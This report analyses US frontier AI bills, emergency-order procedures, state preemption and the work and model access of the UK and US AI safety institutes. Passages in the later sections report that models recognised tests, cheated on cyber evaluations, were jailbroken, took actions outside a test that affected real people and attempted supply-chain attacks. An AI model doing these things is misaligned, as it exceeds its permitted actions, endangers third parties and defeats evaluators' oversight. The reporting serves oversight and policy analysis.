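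California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state itself says the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A developer can therefore correctly conclude that SB 53 does not require it to report an incident and still be sued over that incident.

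Four days before that, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. A judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry under such general laws. Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to say less in public about the risks, contrary to the aim of the frontier laws.

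### What developers still can't find out

The first of the four questions of regulatory certainty, what a developer must do, has a partial answer. No federal frontier law requires developers to submit models for testing, but the practical advice is to submit a model anyway if it is very good at hacking. The June order also envisages a way to ask whether a model is covered. It is still unknown which test results would lead officials to restrict a release, and which safeguards would satisfy them.

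The second question is how long the rules will last, and nobody can answer it. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, and a later president could revoke his just as quickly. In just over four months, his policy went from a cancelled signing to a voluntary framework, an export ban and an accord on self-policing.

Developers also lack certainty across jurisdictions. The June order and the accord don't displace state law, so they don't protect developers from a suit like California's. A letter from the federal government can also cut off customers in countries whose own laws allow the model, a power some European lawmakers described as a "kill switch".

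The fourth question is who decides, and too many bodies have a say. The NSA designates models, CAISI tests them, the Commerce Department controls exports, White House offices make requests, and the FTC, state attorneys general and courts can reach their own conclusions later. Approval from one doesn't bind the others. For example, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test the model's safeguards.

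## Bills for a US federal frontier AI law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed two versions of a national law for frontier AI developers in 2026. On 4 June they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered jobs, education and research. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a much shorter bill that covers only frontier AI.

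Neither text is law. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by 9 September. Eight days later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act is therefore most useful to developers as a guide to where the next Congress may start.

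| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months |
| Very large developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |
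| Outside checks | A licensed verifier examines large developers every six months | Yearly audit for large developers; a licensed verifier also assesses very large ones at least every six months |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports and licenses verifiers | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
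| State laws | A three-year freeze on laws about developing AI models | No "new substantive obligations" on three subjects |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The June draft would have given developers a short period of certainty. Large developers' first safety frameworks and audits would have been due one year after enactment, and the duties would have ended two years after that unless Congress renewed them, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no end date.

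### What each tier must do

The FRONTIER Act adds duties at each tier of developer. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and normally send a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses.

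An auditor checks whether the company has done what it promised in its framework, much as Illinois's auditors will from 2028, while an IVO assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The June draft gave both jobs to the IVO and applied them to every large developer.

The bill could also fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let a company comply fully with a weak framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, would have to review them every year, and would decide how demanding to make them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow".

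Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, which would give them about six months to adapt if the minimum requirements arrived on time. The deadline would still apply if the requirements were late, so developers would have to write their frameworks without knowing what the government would accept.

The duty to hire an IVO avoids this problem because it starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. But the duty never starts if no suitable organisation gets a licence.

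### A developer with $600 million in revenue

The developer in the earlier stolen-weights example has $600 million in annual revenue, which makes it a large developer in New York. Its tier under the FRONTIER Act depends on its AI spending over the past 36 months. If it spent $700 million in that whole period, it is below the $1 billion threshold and stays in the lowest tier. If it spent $700 million each year, its total is $2.1 billion and it counts as large.

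| Duty | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, $700 million over three years | FRONTIER Act, $700 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody | No | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

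If the company spends at the slower rate, the uniform federal rule requires less of it than New York does on everything except incidents. Even its reports on new models might contain little about safety, because the only risk assessments they must describe are those done under a company's framework, and this company wouldn't need a framework.

The June draft would have classed the same company as large because of its revenue, and an IVO would have examined it twice a year. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the spending test, saying it spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good reason to exempt most start-ups, but a weaker one for exempting a company that has trained a model with twice the threshold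 amount of computation, because a frontier model can be dangerous even if it was cheap to develop.

The incident rules are a clear improvement on the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has happened. A developer that discovered a theft at 9 am on 11 January would have to report it by 9 am on 14 January. The June draft would have given it until 26 January.

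"Loss of control" of a model also counts, even if no one is hurt. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but it would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which California said fell below its reporting threshold.

The penalties could also be much higher than New York's. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

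### How safe is safe enough?

IVOs would have to judge whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In its simplest form, with *B* for the expected benefits, *p* for the probability of a catastrophe and *H* for the harm it would do, the test is

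$$B > p \times H$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected harm of $10 billion and approves the safeguards. One that puts it at 3% calculates $30 billion and rejects them. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to say which IVO is right, so a developer couldn't predict the result from the statute, though it could choose its IVO.

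The test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If the benefits in the example rose to $40 billion, both IVOs would approve the same safeguards, even though the risk to the public would not change.

After receiving an IVO's report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill penalises a company that refuses to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to it, but doesn't clearly penalise one that responds and then leaves the problem unsolved. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap, since they must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action". If the IVO thinks a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

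### Where the testing institute fits

The two texts give the US testing institute very different roles. The June draft would have written CAISI into law and given it the central role. Its director would have received incident reports, licensed the IVOs, read their findings, ordered extra audits and referred violations to the Attorney General. The Commerce Secretary would have written the transparency rules in consultation with the director, and the director would have written the rules for IVOs.

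This would have turned a body that tests models by agreement into something close to a regulator. The draft didn't fully resolve the conflict between these roles. If a company shared information with the institute, no level of government could use it to regulate that company's related activities. This protection also covered organisations that evaluate AI, so a developer could have argued that the institute couldn't act on an IVO's audit report.

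The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the institute. It assigns rulemaking, incident reports and licensing to the new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for relying heavily on an office it creates in a single line of its definitions section. The criticism is fair, because the bill calls for three sets of regulations in 180 days but doesn't give the office a budget or staff. An Under Secretary could borrow CAISI's experts, but the bill doesn't require this.

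Neither text makes developers submit models for government testing before release, which OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require.

The House Science Committee approved a separate bill in June, H.R. 9363, which would give the institute a statutory footing while keeping it out of regulation. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to maintain a centre within NIST. The centre would:

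- evaluate American and foreign AI systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction
- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests
- define which systems are important enough to count as "covered", within 180 days
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them

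The text expressly gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST or become a separate agency. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years. Until then, a Commerce Secretary couldn't simply abolish the centre, although Congress could underfund it.

The centre's name is "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the substitute's main text but "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in the amended table of contents.

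If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act without reconciling them, the regulator might be unable to use results from the government's own tests. Like the June draft, H.R. 9363 bans using a company's information to regulate it, which encourages companies to volunteer for tests. But if a voluntary test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might argue that the Commerce Secretary couldn't use the result to justify an emergency order.

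### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would replace interventions like the June export control letter to Anthropic with a defined procedure:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
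3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
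5. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but needs a new finding each time.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

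Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known the basis for the order and what it had to do to get its models back, but it might not have got them back any sooner. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order issued on 27 July could have lasted until 25 October. The real controls ended after 18 days, before the hearing process would have had to finish.

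A court also couldn't have reviewed the order during those 18 days, except on constitutional grounds. The bill bars all other court review of a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, that review never happens. The hearing is a limited substitute because the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, which lets the department that issued the order also judge it.

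Other developers might not learn much either, because the Secretary is required to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, possibly with a classified annex.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would involve a court much sooner. A senior official could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An order that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June would have lapsed at the same time on Monday without such a request. If the government made the request, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but it would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of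 present or imminent severe harm.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to start the challenge, whereas under ARI's plan the government has to justify the order to a judge within days. ARI's version protects developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated order. But officials may need more than a few days to assemble evidence about a new kind of danger, though the order would remain in force once they had filed.

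### Would the procedure replace informal pressure?

The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the Washington court to block any action that bypassed this procedure. This clause would do more for regulatory certainty than the time limits, because it would keep officials from using a different legal power when the procedure was inconvenient.

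The clause, however, applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of officials' grounds. The Commerce Department could still use export controls if it said its concern was foreign military users. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was the real concern, without access to the department's internal discussions.

The clause covers any action with "the purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, which is broad enough to include an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June. But a company that agreed to such a request to stay on good terms with officials is unlikely to sue them over it.

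The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" is also less strict than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, a model could present an imminent catastrophic risk for years without a disaster being close. That reading would give the Secretary wide power to issue orders, though it would also bring more federal actions under the required procedure. ARI's test avoids the ambiguity because it depends on whether severe harm, rather than risk, is present or imminent.

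### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds as the state laws to define a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In the federal bill, the thresholds also limit the emergency power, so setting them correctly matters more.

One objection is that serious harm can fall below the threshold. If officials expected a model to help criminals attack a hospital and kill 30 patients, they couldn't issue an emergency order on that ground. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the threshold can also exclude crimes that AI can repeat easily. A model that carried out 400 separate thefts of $5 million each would cause $2 billion of losses, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

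Officials would also have to predict the scale of a disaster. They might know that a model can break into a water company's control systems, but not whether an attack would injure 10 people or 10,000. The bill gives figures for a disaster's scale but doesn't say how likely a disaster has to be before the risk is "material", so a developer and the Secretary could agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether the law allows an order.

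The thresholds keep an exceptional power from being used on ordinary harms, which police, courts and consumer protection agencies already deal with. ARI uses the phrase "severe harm" without a number, so officials could act in the hospital case, but developers would know less about when to expect an order. A lower casualty threshold, combined with a rule that adds up closely related incidents, would meet the main objections and keep most of the predictability.

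### The dispute over state law

The sponsors and developers want preemption because it would give every company one set of duties. Trahan said that the FRONTIER Act would provide "a single, clear national standard", and OpenAI asks for the same thing in its blueprint. Because the three existing state laws are so similar, the developers' better argument is that other states may write different ones. A company that plans years ahead has reason to want protection against that.

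Opponents worry that a federal law would replace existing duties with weaker ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the June draft, which included the three-year freeze, within hours of its release, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States can also argue that they passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none, and that a state can correct a weak law faster than a divided Congress can.

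The FRONTIER Act is narrower than a general freeze on state AI laws because it covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would lose much of their power to write rules for frontier AI, but would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on protecting children, on how businesses use AI and on what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports, and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation.

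The bill leaves unclear which state laws would survive. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, those states would lose much of their laws. Trahan's office says the clause "is aimed at" the three states' laws, which favours the second reading, while the LessWrong post describes it as stopping states from passing new laws, which favours the first. A court would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary. The meaning of "new" could determine whether the developer with $600 million in revenue needs a safety framework.

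The clause may also leave a large gap. A state could prohibit the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025. The state could argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't affect such a law because it wouldn't require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill could then block a state's modest paperwork rule but not a ban that worried developers much more.

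### ARI's federal floor

ARI proposes a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. A company that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, provided the federal duty was at least as protective. If New York and the federal government both required a report within 72 hours, one report would satisfy both. A company would still need any audit that a state required and the federal government didn't.

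The federal duties would be stricter than those in the FRONTIER Act and would reach some smaller developers. ARI would cover any company that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set binding standards for safety frameworks and update them on a fixed schedule. Updates could make the standards stricter but could never reduce the margin of safety. Developers wouldn't know the next standard in advance, but they would know it wouldn't be weaker, so they would have little reason to delay safety work in the hope of a more lenient rule.

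ARI also doubts that enough good private verifiers exist. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Later, accredited IVOs could help check whether companies followed their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks were adequate. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would have four business days to report a major change. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

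If federal standards turned out to be weak, the floor would protect the public better than the FRONTIER Act, because states could set stricter ones. Developers would face less uniform rules, though, and would have to compare each state duty with its federal counterpart. Comparing two deadlines for the same report would be easy, but people would dispute whether a yearly state audit is more protective than continuous federal supervision. ARI doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes in advance, so a developer might have to wait for a court to decide which duties it still owed.

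## What an AI safety institute is asked to do, and its access to models

H.R. 9363 and OpenAI's blueprint would both write the US testing institute into law, but only OpenAI's plan would eventually require developers to hand over their models. The two proposals would change different parts of the institute's mandate, which consists of the work it does, the risks it studies and what it can require others to do.

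In 2025 Britain and the United States both changed what their AI safety institutes work on, but neither gave its institute the power to demand access to a model. The EU's AI Office has that power by law, and a proposal in the UK Parliament would give it to Britain's AISI.

### Five kinds of work

An AI safety institute's first task is to test models. The UK's institute, AISI, picks models by estimating how likely they are to have harmful capabilities, based on training computation and how widely available they will be, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It considers both openly released and restricted models. The American institute, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

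The institutes also do research, much of it on whether their own tests work. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a real user. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

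AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project had awarded grants to 60 projects by February 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute shouldn't become a research funder because doing so could overstretch its technical staff.

Guidance and standards are a third task. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. The American institute helps industry write voluntary standards.

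Institutes also advise ministers, who often need to know how fast a danger is growing. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the two estimates give very different growth:

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

A minister who relied on the older figure would have planned for tasks about three times as long, when the newer figure implied almost six times as long. Two later models exceeded both trends. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns findings like these into advice for businesses.

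The fifth task is work with institutes abroad, which ranges from sharing test methods to defending national interests.

### A test from start to finish

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They published a summary and a technical report of more than 40 pages, so outsiders can follow most of what they did.

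The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, the American institute announced an agreement with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

UK AISI does much of its work before it receives a model. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published two days after the Sonnet release, the institute designs and approves its experiments and drafts the report in advance. This saves time once the model arrives and commits the testers to a method before they see any results. To prevent leaks, AISI gives each company and each test a code name and limits access to staff on a named list.

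For Sonnet, the institutes then tested what the model could do. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests. They set questions, usually graded by another AI model with a human check. They also gave the model software tools and multi-step tasks, and had scientists examine it as it worked. For comparison, they used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. These were some of the results, taken from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

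| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| "Apprentice" challenges, from a set of 47 that included 32 private ones | UK | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving another AI model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% solved |
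| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% solved |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On 40 challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge. If each challenge is treated as an independent trial, the standard error of Sonnet's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{40}} \approx 0.074$$

or about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap. NIST itself warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

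The biology results depended heavily on how the testers set up the model. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models and usually much worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it access to bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. AISI didn't publish its own biology results.

Both institutes also tried to get past the model's safeguards. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks, most of which worked. The UK institute also used private ones and found that it could routinely get past the version of the safeguards it tested.

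The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released Sonnet, but the decision to release was Anthropic's alone. NIST cautioned that the jailbreak results weren't enough on their own to determine the model's risks, and that other developers' safeguards had similar weaknesses. The decision was defensible because Sonnet's capabilities were modest.

By 2026 the same kind of test was producing more worrying results. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried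 no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### After an alarming result

An institute is usually most useful when it reports problems early enough for the developer to fix them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both institutes several versions of its jailbreak filters before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes looked for weaknesses, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the filters. This is better than a single test just before launch, because the developer can still change the product.

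An institute can also warn the rest of its government, and another body may then act on the warning. CAISI convened experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, to give feedback on its work, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. When a Commerce Department official defended the June export controls on Anthropic's models, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department responsible for the analysis. An institute without powers can therefore greatly affect a developer, which may never see the advice that led to the government's decision.

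A third option is to publish results, though UK AISI has said it can't release all of its own because they often contain sensitive material. After testing Mythos Preview, it published its main findings and told organisations to attend to basics such as security updates and access controls.

None of these tests certifies a model as safe. The trade association techUK (2024) described AISI's tests as early warnings of potential harm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, uses a definition under which an organisation is accountable when someone can observe what it does and a competent body can make it justify itself and impose consequences. By that definition, AISI can supply information about a model but can't hold its developer accountable.

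### From safety to security

When the British government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a smaller change than it might seem, because bias was not among the priorities AISI had listed less than four months earlier: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. The government also put more emphasis on crime, though AISI's team on societal effects had already begun to study criminal misuse.

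AISI's later publications cover fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and biology, as expected, but they also include a large study of how chatbots persuade people, a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and research on whether models would sabotage safety research. In May 2026 UK AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examines how well today's oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and how those methods could degrade. Whether people can keep control of the systems they build is a central question of AI safety in the older sense. The new name seems to have changed the government's description of the institute more than its research.

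The American instructions of June 2025 made a bigger change. ETCentric lists them. CAISI kept the core of the old job, which was to test for dangers in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help develop voluntary standards. It gained several tasks that concern American competitiveness:

- assess the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems
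- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments
- work to ensure American dominance of international AI standards

The listed risks all concern national security and don't include loss of control over AI or broader harm to society. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute's standards had been voluntary.

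These additions fit awkwardly with testing, because a foreign regulator could reasonably wonder whether a body ordered to oppose burdensome foreign rules would publish a finding that supported one. CAISI's work on foreign models matches its instructions. In July 2026, it and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. But CAISI also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which would have suited its predecessor equally well. A halt in CAISI's publications has since made it harder to compare its work with its instructions.

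### Who has agreed to share models

The American institute has announced agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated their terms to reflect the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Meta signed the White House accord in September but isn't named in either announcement.

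Britain's AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

A company with an agreement can still withhold a great deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, testers can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. "Grey-box" access lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on their own data. "White-box" access gives them a full view of the internals, which can reveal dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss.

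AISI has said it needs to be able to switch safeguards off, train the model further, and use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to see the company's own test results. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving testers deeper access. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out trade secrets such as the model's size. A leaked record of successful jailbreaks would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each tester can see. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that even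 full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

### Two days with a model

If a developer offered AISI two days with a new model shortly before launch, AISI could not complete even the lightest tier of testing it described in 2024. That tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, AISI would spend another week or two on tailored attacks and some expert probing. The most serious cases would take several more weeks.

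A short test can easily miss a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, the chance of seeing no success at all is

$$0.7^2 = 49\% \text{ in two attempts} \qquad 0.7^{10} \approx 3\% \text{ in ten attempts}$$

Testers with time for only two attempts would have had about an even chance of concluding that the model couldn't do it.

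The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days of access as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get closer to two days. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that in three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

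A developer might instead offer a month with a weaker version of the model. If that version still has its safeguards, testers may think the model can't do a task when it is only refusing to. An earlier version without safeguards is more useful, and AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models because companies can supply them sooner. This works only if the final model is similar enough, and there is no agreed way to measure similarity. The developer could fairly reply that a 20-day test has the same weakness, since the model may change during testing.

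The institute should probably accept either offer, because a dangerous ability found in a two-day test is still real. The risk is that a test finds nothing and the company advertises it as a government test. AISI could reduce this risk by always publishing how long it had, which version it tested and whether the safeguards were on. An embarrassed company might offer less next time, but it would have less reason to take offence if AISI published the same details for every company.

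### How access came under threat in 2026

A test of another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, gave developers a safety reason to limit access. AISI asked the model to find hidden data in a simulated network. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model also attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on.

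eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and has since stopped leaving the internet on as standard. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. The conditions that make a test informative, a capable model with no safeguards in a realistic setting, also make it dangerous if the testers' own security fails.

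The US government posed the larger threat to AISI's access. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

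The request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold their models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Officials wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) quotes one official, who pointed out that both companies are American and called the request "our policy with every new frontier model".

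Securing domestic systems first is a reasonable aim, since a model that is very good at hacking could do harm if it leaked from a foreign tester. But the claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier testing of Mythos 5, which went ahead even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US review. Officials may always have wanted to go first and previously finished in time, but if so, neither AISI nor the public knew the rule.

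On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) but got no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned 17 days after the Politico report. For Anthropic, the interruption lasted at least 32 days because it had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

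AISI kept working in the meantime, and on 28 September it published findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute can always test a model once it is on sale, but the developer then has less chance to fix a problem before people encounter it, and the public version may have safeguards and usage limits that hide what the model can do. The October reversal allows companies to share models with AISI but doesn't oblige them to. An objection from a developer's own government can now stop a British test that both the company and AISI want.

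### Does a test in one country count in another?

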